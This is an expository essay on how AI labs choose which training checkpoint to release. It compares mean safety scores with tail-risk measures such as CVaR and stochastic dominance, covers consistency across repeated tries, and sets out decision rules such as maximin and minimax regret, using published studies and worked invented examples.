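# Choosing AI checkpoints for worst-case safety or for best average score

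## How a lab ends up with several checkpoints to choose from

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in a training run. By the time a lab wants to release a model, it has many checkpoints. It must release one of them, release a model built from one, or decide that none is good enough. Any version the lab is considering for release is called a candidate.

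Labs mostly compare candidates by averaging their results over a large set of tests. But the candidate with the best average may not be the least likely to produce a severe failure, which is an output or action far more harmful than an ordinary error.

### From training steps to release candidates

At each step of training, the software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions were, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Every so many steps it saves the weights to disk, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Early checkpoints are far worse than late ones. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write how-to instructions, scored eight checkpoints from the main training run of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The score rose from 0.09 at step 9,000 to 7.10 at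 step 187,000 and 10.43 at step 928,646. Further training can also lower the score. When the institute turned its one-billion-weight model from a raw text predictor into an assistant, the score fell from 6.39 to 5.96.

Pretraining, the long first phase, fits the model to a very large collection of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes those that a checker rated highly more likely.

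Most developers publish only the finished weights, if that, so it is hard to see where in this sequence they choose between checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the institute's next family of models. Training the 32-billion-weight version took about 56 days, including roughly nine of post-training, and the team was choosing between checkpoints for much of that time. Late in the first phase, it did two training runs in parallel, merged the results and ran evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep. For supervised fine-tuning, it trained four copies in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (which controls how much the weights change at each step), then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and confirming the checkpoint.

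For that last choice, the team picked the best candidates by their scores on its evaluation suite, then tested each with informal "vibe-test" questions. The version that went forward was a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. For preference tuning, the team did a similar search over learning rate and amount of data, and found that stopping early mattered. The last stage, reinforcement learning, produced two releases. The team released the model after 750 steps, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as a new version. It stopped there because it had run out of computing power, although performance was still improving.

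A lab can also get different models without meaning to. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same recipe gives a different model when the seed changes. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier post-training recipe from the same institute, reports that scores after fine-tuning varied noticeably with the seed. The team kept the best single run at each model size, which is selection by average score. A single run can also yield many candidates. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave them 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run, with a median accuracy gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst.

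Other variants are deliberate. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) post-trained copies of four open models for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, or for both at once. Plaut tested them on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important, and a grader model scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Across training configurations, safer variants tended to be less helpful (R² = 0.77, so a straight line accounts for about three quarters of the variation). Variants trained for both goals at once fell along the same line.

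Choosing between checkpoints probably doesn't always require trading safety against capability. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that Ettinger and colleagues trained to reason step by step, the safety score rose from 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 70.7 after reinforcement learning, and nearly all the capability scores rose too.

The release candidates come at the end of this process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Its results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards, so one checkpoint can yield more than one candidate.

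### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation consists of items (questions or tasks), a grader that judges each response, and a rule for turning the judgements into a score. The mean score is the average over all items, which usually count equally.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used a typical safety benchmark, SORRY-Bench. It contains 440 requests that a model should refuse, ten in each of 44 categories. A second language model, trained on human judgements, grades whether each response gave substantial help with the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the tested model fulfilled. Every fulfilled request counts equally, whether it involves insults or terrorism, and however harmful the response was. Fraser and colleagues show two responses to the same hate-speech request that were both marked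 as fulfilled, although one was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic.

Graders sometimes make large mistakes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested models on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful request past a model's refusal training. Using an automatic grader, they estimated an average failure rate of 0.528, but an audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 0.278.

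The model's own output is another source of noise. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that when one fixed set of weights answered the same harmful prompts repeatedly, its responses flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature zero. A small gap between two checkpoints on a safety test may therefore reflect chance variation in their responses rather than a difference between the checkpoints.

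Labs run several kinds of evaluation before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists those the company used for ChatGPT updates. Capability evaluations measure how well the model does useful work such as mathematics, coding and chat. Safety evaluations check whether it meets a required standard, mostly against malicious users, and can block a launch. In red-teaming, people inside or outside the company try to make the model fail. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk with each candidate, and ran small trials in which some users got the new model.

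A red-team result is a different kind of evidence from a mean score. Red-team testers adapt to what they see, so when they find a failure, they prove that it exists but don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. When they find none, the result is only as informative as their search was thorough.

The same model can do better on some kinds of evaluation and worse on others. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 beat its predecessor on most capability evaluations but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The safety instructions on the company's own website reduced this problem. A single average across all the evaluations would have hidden the difference between the capability and safety results.

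### Why equal scores do not mean equal behaviour

Two candidate checkpoints with the same mean score do about equally well on inputs like those in the test, but the score doesn't measure how they do on other kinds of input. Many settings of the weights can give the same results on the test and different results on those other inputs.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on new data of the kind they were trained on. Something arbitrary, such as the random seed, then determines which of these models it returns.

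Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, which makes them interchangeable for most purposes. When the same pictures were heavily pixelated, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on the standard test did not help predict which copies would do better on the pixelated pictures, since the correlations were weak and none was clearly different from zero.

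If the models had learned the wrong thing from the training data, identically trained copies should all show the same defect, but these copies diverged. How much they diverged depended on the test. Changing the brightness of the pictures produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, while photographs of objects in unusual settings produced about twice the normal spread for this classifier. Underspecification makes only some behaviours unpredictable, and the standard test does not show which ones.

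The evidence on language model safety is more recent. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, five times each with different seeds, and saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data for the same number of passes had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Random sampling of responses may account for part of that gap. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful on average in every case, so the seed mainly affected how much more harmful they became.

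Chang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, which let them test whether identically trained models fail on the same prompts. They took base models from 25 data mixtures, with three pretraining seeds per mixture, and gave each base model the same safety training twice, using a different seed each time. This produced 150 models with one billion weights each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers calculated each model's failure rate on every prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models.

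Two models from the same pretraining run had almost the same weak points, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. For the overall failure rate, however, the data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error.

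Because pretraining is expensive, a lab's candidates for release will usually descend from one pretraining run, and on these results they may share most of their weak points. Choosing among them would then remove fewer vulnerabilities than the number of candidates suggests. But the post-training seed in this experiment changed only the order of the training examples. Real candidates also differ in learning rate, data and length of training, so there is reason to expect them to vary more. Even in this experiment, only 75% of the prompts that broke one checkpoint at least nine times in ten broke the other as often, though sampling noise explains some of that difference. Nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial model.

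### The choice and its notation

A few symbols make it easier to compare ways of choosing.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | a candidate |
| *s* | a scenario: one way things could go after release, including who uses the model, what they ask and what attackers try |
| *V*(*c*, *s*) | the value of releasing *c* if *s* comes about, counting benefits and harms |
| *p* | the failure rate: the chance that one conversation contains a given severe failure |
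| *h* | the severity: the harm from one such failure |
| *N* | the number of conversations over the period in question |

The expected number of failures is *N* × *p*. In an invented example, candidate A has a mean score of 72 and a failure rate of one in 100,000, while candidate B has a mean score of 71 and a failure rate of one in a million. Over ten million conversations, A would produce about 100 severe failures and B about 10. A 440-item safety test would very likely find no failures in either, so A would look better. Whether A's extra point is worth 90 more failures depends on *h* and on how much the point matters to users.

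A lab can release the candidate with the best average, on the view that the average reflects what most users get. A lab that cares most about the worst case would instead find each candidate's lowest value of *V*(*c*, *s*) and choose the candidate whose lowest value is highest. A compromise is to set a safety limit, such as a maximum *p* for a given kind of failure, discard every candidate that exceeds it, and choose the one with the best average among the rest. When one candidate is both the most capable and the safest, all these rules lead to the same choice.

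The lab can also decline to release any of them, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026. An older model then usually stays in service. That model also has a failure rate, so it belongs in the comparison as another candidate.

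## What averages, percentiles and tail averages say about failures

In the invented comparison, candidate A has a higher mean score than candidate B but ten times as many severe failures. One objection is that averages hide the tail, the small share of cases with the worst outcomes. A lab might use either of two averages here, and the objection is much stronger against one than the other.

### The mean score is not expected harm

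The mean score counts every failure equally. Expected harm is also an average, but it weights each kind of failure by how often it will happen and how bad it is. If each kind has a failure rate *p* and severity *h*, expected harm per conversation is *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + ⋯.

Suppose two checkpoints each answer 1,000 requests. The first gives 20 bad answers, all minor, with a harm of 1 each. The second gives ten bad answers, nine of them minor and one with a harm of 1,000. The second has the higher mean score, 99% against 98%, but its average harm per request is about 1.01, roughly fifty times the first's 0.02.

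Besides differences in severity, a test's mix of items may also be very different from what users ask. SORRY-Bench, for example, gives every category of request the same weight, regardless of how often people make such requests.

So someone can consistently defend averages and reject the mean score. If the probabilities and severities are right, expected harm already counts a catastrophic failure in full. The much narrower question that remains is whether such a failure should count for more than its probability times its severity.

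In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also object to the second kind of average. Some training methods keep the average harmfulness of a model's responses below a limit, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. How much they offset depends on the scale. In one of their experiments, safe responses get harm scores well below zero, which cancel out the positive scores of harmful responses. If harmless responses score zero, they can't cancel out harmful ones, but the average can still stay below the limit despite a few terrible responses if they are rare enough.

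The weakness of expected harm is mostly practical. A lab can measure a mean score, but expected harm is harder to measure because there is no agreed list of severities and the probabilities of the worst failures are the hardest to estimate.

### Five summaries of the same losses

Suppose a lab has decided how severe each failure is and tests two candidates, X and Y, on 1,000 prompts. X has a loss of 1 on every prompt, perhaps because its answers are always a little vague. Y has a loss of 0 on 990 prompts and 90 on each of the other ten. In the table, *L* is the loss on a prompt and *q* is the share of all prompts, counted from the worst, that the lab wants to examine.

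| Summary | Formula | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of all *L*, divided by the number of prompts | 1 | 0.9 |
| 95th percentile (value at risk) | smallest *x* for which at least 95% of prompts have *L* ≤ *x* | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | lowest value, over all thresholds *t*, of *t* + mean of max(*L* − *t*, 0) / *q*, with *q* = 0.05 | 1 | 18 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | the same with *q* = 0.01 | 1 | 90 |
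| Worst observed case | largest *L* | 1 | 90 |

Y does slightly better on the mean, and it also does better on the 95th percentile, known in finance as value at risk. Y's 95th percentile loss is zero, and it would still be zero if Y lost 9,000 on each of those ten prompts, or if it failed on 50 prompts instead of ten. A percentile marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how large the losses are beyond that point.

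CVaR (conditional value at risk) averages the losses inside the tail. For Y, the worst 5% of 1,000 prompts consists of the ten failures and 40 faultless answers, so the average is 900 / 50 = 18. The worst 1% contains only the failures, and the average is 90. CVaR is still an average, so a value of 18 could equally mean that Y lost 18 on each of 50 prompts.

Papers often give a simpler formula for CVaR than the one in the table: the average of all losses at or beyond the percentile. Liu and colleagues give both. The simpler formula gives the wrong answer when many prompts tie at the percentile. Y's 95th percentile is zero and all 1,000 prompts have a loss of at least zero, so the simpler formula averages the entire test and gives 0.9. The formula in the table gives the correct value, 0 + 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, at a threshold of zero. Ties at zero will be common on a safety test where most responses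 are harmless.

The worst observed case is the summary closest to maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It depends on a single response, so one grading error can determine it, and adding prompts can never improve it.

Y does less harm on average, but X is better on every measure of the tail except the percentile. Someone who prefers X has to explain why. They might say that a loss of 90 is worse than ninety losses of 1, but then the scale is wrong, and that loss should have been scored above 90. Or they might dislike gambles and accept a slightly higher average loss to avoid one.

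A better reason is that the numbers are uncertain. Y's mean loss depends entirely on the ten prompts it failed. If it had failed 12, its mean loss would have been 1.08, and X would have been better on that measure too. If the lab drew its prompts at random from a large pool, chance would typically move the number of failures by about three in either direction. The mean can't really separate X from Y because it is so sensitive to the tail it supposedly ignores.

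### Comparing candidates at every tail share

Instead of picking one tail share, the lab can look at all of them. It computes the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, the worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. If one candidate does at least as well as another at every share, it has second-order stochastic dominance over it. In symbols, X dominates Y if CVaR*q*(X) ≤ CVaR*q*(Y) for every *q* above 0 and up to 1. At *q* = 1 the tail is the whole test, so the dominant candidate's mean loss is no higher either. Anyone who is averse to risk and prefers smaller losses should then choose it, whatever their exact degree of caution. (First-order dominance is stricter. It requires a candidate to be at least as good at every percentile.)

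Neither X nor Y dominates. For any share *q* above 1%, Y's average loss in the worst *q* is 0.9 / *q*, which is below 1 only when *q* exceeds 90%. X is therefore better at every share below 90%, and Y is better above that.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) compared language models using stochastic dominance, a method economists had used for decades. They combined eight automatic metrics into one number for each response, using 5,000 samples from a dataset of instructions, and compared the resulting distributions. Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so they measured how far each pair of models was from it. Their violation ratio is the total squared gap between the two models' curves where the first model is behind, divided by the total squared gap over the whole range. It is 0 if the first model dominates and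 1 if the second does. They ranked each model by its average ratio against all the others.

Flan-T5, an older model, came close to last on these rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic based on how often a model beats the others. We can infer little from this large difference about how dominance would differ from expected harm, because expected harm takes into account the margin of each win and loss, which a win rate discards.

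Relaxing dominance also removes the guarantee about the mean, which holds only for strict dominance. In the X and Y example, the violation ratio for X over Y is about 0.0014, so X counts as almost perfectly dominant even though Y has the lower mean loss.

### Whether the summaries disagree on real models

It is easy to invent numbers on which the summaries disagree. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 real language models, several of them now old. Each model answered 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects once. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, without seeing the name of the model that wrote it.

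The method turns the grades into four numbers between 0 and 1, one for each kind of harm, weighted towards the harshest grader. It combines them as *H* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)(1 − *h*₄), so *H* is high if any one of the four is. It then converts *H* to a "log-risk", *L* = −log(1 − *H*), which stretches the top of the scale, so an *H* of 0.9 becomes 2.3, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. A model's 901 values of *L* are its loss distribution.

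| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR, worst 5% | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 3.30–4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 3.48–4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 3.34–4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 4.07–4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 4.95–5.61 |
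| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 5.11–6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 6.65–9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 6.89–10.17 |

The mean and CVaR rank the models in almost the same order. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, with Claude slightly lower on the mean and Gemini lower on CVaR. Their intervals overlap, which leaves little confidence in the difference but doesn't prove that it is due to chance.

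No pair of models in the table fits the stronger conclusion by Abhishek and colleagues that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Claude Sonnet 4.5's CVaR is less than a third of DeepSeek Chat's, but its mean is also only about an eighth as large. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, though Abhishek and colleagues present them as a case where looking at the tail reverses the decision. The interval for the difference between their CVaRs runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so there may be no difference.

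This is decent evidence in favor of using averages. The mean in this study accounts for severity, so it is closer to expected harm than to a mean score, and it ranks the models in nearly the same order as the tail does. But the worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts, and one answer to each provides almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. The models also come from different companies, and their mean log-risk varies nearly 14-fold. A model that is much worse overall will probably be worse in the tail too. Checkpoints from one training run are usually closer in quality, so the mean and the tail could more easily rank them differently.

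The graders are a bigger worry than the choice of summary. Two of the three were also being tested, and one of those, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came first. Leaving out GPT-5.1 as a grader did not change the CVaR ranking, but leaving out either of the others reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. Switching from CVaR to the mean reversed only one pair. The researchers did not check the grades against human judgements. A model that refuses to answer can also get a low log-risk without helping anyone.

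The researchers treat log-risk as a score whose order is meaningful but whose size is not a calibrated amount of harm. A percentile depends only on the order of scores, but a mean or a CVaR also depends on the distances between them, so changing the scale can change the rankings. Averaging *H* instead of log-risk ranks Mistral Large (0.413) as safer than DeepSeek Chat (0.434), reversing their order in the table. Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also swap places on CVaR when it is calculated from *H*. Taking the logarithm therefore affected the rankings about as much as looking at the tail did.

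### Hard cases as a guide to the average

A lab that cares only about average performance might still want to look at hard cases, because scores on them may predict average performance better than the measured average does. When every checkpoint gets the easy questions right, including those questions only shrinks the differences between the checkpoints' average scores.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, built a selection rule on this idea. They trained three small models on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. To score a checkpoint, they ranked the questions from the preceding 100 steps by the model's uncertainty, measured by how low a probability it gave to the words of its own answers. They then averaged the rewards on the most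 uncertain few per cent. With eight questions per step, the top 3% is only 24 questions. The rule uses only data already in the training logs, so it takes almost no extra computation.

The researchers then tested the chosen checkpoints on four mathematics benchmarks, which gave 12 combinations of model and benchmark for each of three training sets. Counting near-ties, the rule picked the best checkpoint in six, nine and five of the 12 combinations, respectively. The usual method, which picks the checkpoint with the highest average reward on a separate validation set, picked the best one in four of 12 with the first training set and none with the second.

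These are small margins on noisy tests. In one of the rule's better results, the checkpoint it chose scored 56.7% on a set of 50 competition problems, against 52.5% for the checkpoint with the best validation reward. The difference is about two problems, and scores varied by several points between training runs. On another benchmark, the same checkpoints did slightly worse than the validation choice. The researchers also tuned the share of questions, between 3% and 10% in their main examples, on one of their four test benchmarks. None of the models had more than about a billion weights.

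Even if the result holds for larger models, it concerns later accuracy, not harm. CVaR selects the cases that went worst, but this rule selects the cases where the model was least sure, so its score would never include a disastrous answer that the model gave confidently.

### One try or every try

An average over single tries also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same prompts each time. Suppose two candidates both answer correctly 97% of the time. One always fails on the same 3% of prompts, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on each try at any prompt. With four tries per prompt, the first candidate answers 97% of prompts correctly on all four, and the second about 89% (0.97⁴).

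Two measures separate these cases. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks where at least one of *k* tries succeeds, so it scores each task by its best try. Pass^*k* is the share where all *k* succeed, so it scores each task by its worst try.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the corresponding best-try measure. Across all 18 models, the gap between the best-try and every-try measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage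 points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

The benchmark makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Miscounting mugs is also not a severe failure. The result is about consistency, and a model could be perfectly consistent while giving a dangerous answer every time.

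On longer tasks, models can rank differently by consistency than by single-try accuracy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 tries at each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by single-try accuracy, at 58.31%, but second by the share of tasks it completed on all 20 tries, at 46.89%. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% when one success in three tries was enough and 77.1% when all three had to succeed, although that test had only 17 tasks.

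For severe failures, the measure of whether a model succeeds on every try is usually closer to what a lab needs to know. If a model will carry out the same kind of task millions of times, a success on one try does not undo the damage from a failure on another.

### How large the tail should be

Critics can fairly object that the tail share in CVaR is arbitrary. A lab may pick a different checkpoint depending on whether it looks at the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of cases. Liu and colleagues, who use CVaR, concede the point. There seems to be no accepted procedure for setting the share, in AI or in the other fields that use CVaR. People take it from a regulation, or try several values and see how much the answer changes. Work on energy often uses shares between 1% and 10%.

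Their experiments suggest that the choice can matter. They trained versions of a very small model, with 70 million weights, to write positive film reviews, optimising each version for a different share of the worst outcomes. On the worst 20% of outcomes, the version trained on the worst 10% scored 0.66 and the version trained on the worst 90% scored 0.29 (higher is better). On the worst 80%, the first version scored 0.79 and the second 0.89. Results varied by about 0.25 between training runs, so this reversal could be noise, but we would expect it from training for different goals.

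In other cases the choice of share hardly matters. When Abhishek and colleagues changed it from 5% to 10% or to 2.5%, each change reversed the order of only one of the 55 pairs of models. In the X and Y example, X wins at every share below 90%, so any share small enough to count as a tail gives the same answer.

The mean is CVaR with a share of 100%, but that share is less arbitrary than 5% when losses are in real units of harm. The mean is then expected harm, and there is a long-standing argument for minimising expected harm but no comparable argument for using 5%. A mean score is easier to criticise as arbitrary, because its weights depend on which items the test's designers happened to include.

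The more serious problem is that the average loss in the worst 5% depends on which prompts are in the test. Adding 9,000 easy prompts to the example, on which neither candidate loses anything, cuts Y's average loss in the worst 5% from 18 to 1.8 and leaves X's at 1, though neither candidate has changed. In the worst 10%, Y now has the lower average loss, at 0.9 against X's 1. The worst 5% of a test full of provocations might correspond to one real conversation in a million, or to one in a hundred.

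Papers also differ on which cases the tail contains. Abhishek and colleagues take the worst prompts, with one response to each. Liu and colleagues train on the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts. The second approach can detect a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer to an ordinary question, but averaging over prompts can hide a prompt to which every response is terrible. The first approach would put that prompt at the very bottom of the distribution.

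A lab can partly address this by choosing the prompts and the share before it sees any results, so nobody can pick the share that favours their preferred candidate. It can also report the mean and the tail average at a range of shares. If one candidate is ahead on all of these measures, the choice of share doesn't matter. If the curves cross, as they do for X and Y, the lab at least knows how much weight it would have to put on the tail to change its decision.

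## Expected value, maximin and minimax regret as rules for choosing

Means and tail averages summarise how a candidate did on one set of prompts. A release decision also depends on what happens after release, especially who uses the model and for what, which tests can't determine. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty, including expected value, maximin and minimax regret. All three require a list of scenarios and an estimate of how well each candidate would do in each one. The expected value rule also requires a probability for each scenario.

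### Three rules, three different choices

Suppose a lab is considering three candidates and three scenarios. In the first, people mostly ask the model ordinary questions. In the second, many of them leave it to work alone on long tasks. In the third, attackers use it heavily. In this invented table, 0 is the value of releasing nothing.

| Candidate | Ordinary use | Heavy autonomous use | Hostile use | Expected value | Lowest value | Largest regret |
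|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | −20 | 89.5 | −20 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 30 | 84.75 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 40 | 48.75 | 40 | 50 |

The lab calculates the expected value by multiplying each value by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, A's expected value is 0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 70 − 0.05 × 20 = 89.5. This is the highest of the three, so the lab would choose A under this rule.

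Maximin ignores the probabilities and compares the candidates' lowest values, so it picks C. The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) assigned a loss to each combination of a decision and a true state of the world, and proved under weak conditions that some decision minimizes the largest possible loss. Minimizing the largest loss is the same as maximizing the lowest value. According to Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, Wald said only that the rule might appeal to some people, and never argued that they ought to follow it.

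Savage, also a statistician, proposed a different version in 1951. It compares each candidate with the best one available in the same scenario:

*R*(*c*, *s*) = highest value of any candidate in *s* − *V*(*c*, *s*)

Here *R* is the regret, and the rule picks the candidate whose largest regret is smallest. The best values in the three scenarios are 100, 75 and 40. A's regrets are 0, 5 and 60, B's are 10, 0 and 10, and C's are 50, 30 and 0, so minimax regret picks B. Savage called *R* "loss" and disliked the word "regret", partly because it suggests that people always find out what they missed. A lab usually doesn't find out, because it never sees how the checkpoints it held back would have done in public.

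TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) describes minimax regret as a good rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards. A lab might like it for the same reason.

### How much depends on the probabilities

A's expected value is only 4.75 higher than B's. If the lab keeps heavy autonomous use at 15% and moves probability from ordinary to hostile use, each percentage point moved lowers A's expected value by 1.2 and B's by 0.6. B overtakes A when hostile use reaches about 13%, and C overtakes B only at 77%.

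Two people who disagree about releasing A or B may therefore both accept expected value and differ only about how likely attacks are. Better evidence could settle their disagreement if it gave them good reason to think the chance is above or below 13%. But someone who is confident that the chance is 5% and still prefers B is rejecting expected value, at least for these numbers.

The 5% is the chance that attackers become heavy users, not the share of conversations that come from attackers. If the lab knew that exactly 5% of conversations would be hostile, it would have only one scenario, and all three rules would pick the candidate with the highest value in it.

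A lab with no idea of the probabilities could treat the scenarios as equally likely, which decision theorists call the Laplace rule. The averages are then 50 for A, 65 for B and 45 for C, so B wins. But the result depends on how finely the lab divides up the scenarios, as Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*. If the lab lists six kinds of ordinary use with the same values, A wins. If it lists eight kinds of hostile use instead, C wins. Expected value with real probabilities does not have this problem, because splitting hostile use into two kinds also splits its 5% probability between them, and the total stays the same.

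Savage also applied minimax regret to groups whose members want the same thing but disagree about probabilities. Suppose one researcher puts hostile use at 5% and another puts it at 30%, and both put heavy autonomous use at 15%. Releasing B instead of A lowers expected value by 4.75 on the first researcher's figures, and releasing A instead of B lowers it by 10.25 on the second's. The group rule compares each option's largest loss on any member's figures and picks the option for which that loss is smallest, which is B. Savage admitted that this is undemocratic, since an opinion has the same influence whether one person holds it or fifty do. Members could also gain by lying about their probabilities.

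### What each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy, which are general conditions that a sensible rule might have to meet. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate these axioms. Some are easy to accept. For example, a rule should rank all the options in a single order from best to worst, and an option that is better than another in every scenario should rank above it. The Laplace rule, maximin and minimax regret all meet these conditions but differ on three others.

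| Condition | Laplace rule | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not change how the others rank | Yes | Yes | No |
| Splitting a scenario into identical copies changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every option in one scenario changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

Each rule fails exactly one of the three. To see maximin's failure, suppose the lab installs a filter that blocks many attacks and adds 60 to every candidate's value in hostile use. Those values become 40, 90 and 100, and the lowest values across all scenarios become 40 for A, 75 for B and 45 for C. Maximin now picks B instead of C, although the filter helped all three equally. A supporter of maximin would probably find this reasonable, because attacks are no longer the main concern.

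Failing an axiom does not rule out a method, since no method can meet every plausible axiom. Gustafsson proved that no method can meet five of them together. The first two are the first two conditions in the table. The third is that the ranking does not go in circles. The fourth is that two options rank equally if swapping the results of two scenarios turns one option into the other. The fifth is that an option ranks above another if it is never worse and is better in at least one scenario.

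Maximin breaks that last condition. It would rate C the same as a candidate with values of 100, 75 and 40, because both have a lowest value of 40. Savage's remedy was to discard any option that another one beats in this way before choosing.

### Adding a candidate that nobody would release

Minimax regret's failure causes more trouble in practice. Suppose someone adds a fourth candidate, D, with values of 0, 0 and 110, perhaps a model that is excellent at repelling attacks and useless for everything else. Its expected value is 5.5 and its lowest value is 0, so neither of the other rules would pick it. But D raises the best value in hostile use from 40 to 110, so every other candidate's regret in that scenario rises by 70.

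| Candidate | Ordinary use | Heavy autonomous use | Hostile use | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 130 | 130 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 100 | 75 | 0 | 100 |

The rule rejects D but now picks C instead of B. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in the 1950s. Savage compared the result to a customer who is about to buy a chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and takes a duck. In a lab with dozens of checkpoints, whoever decides which ones to compare can therefore influence which one wins.

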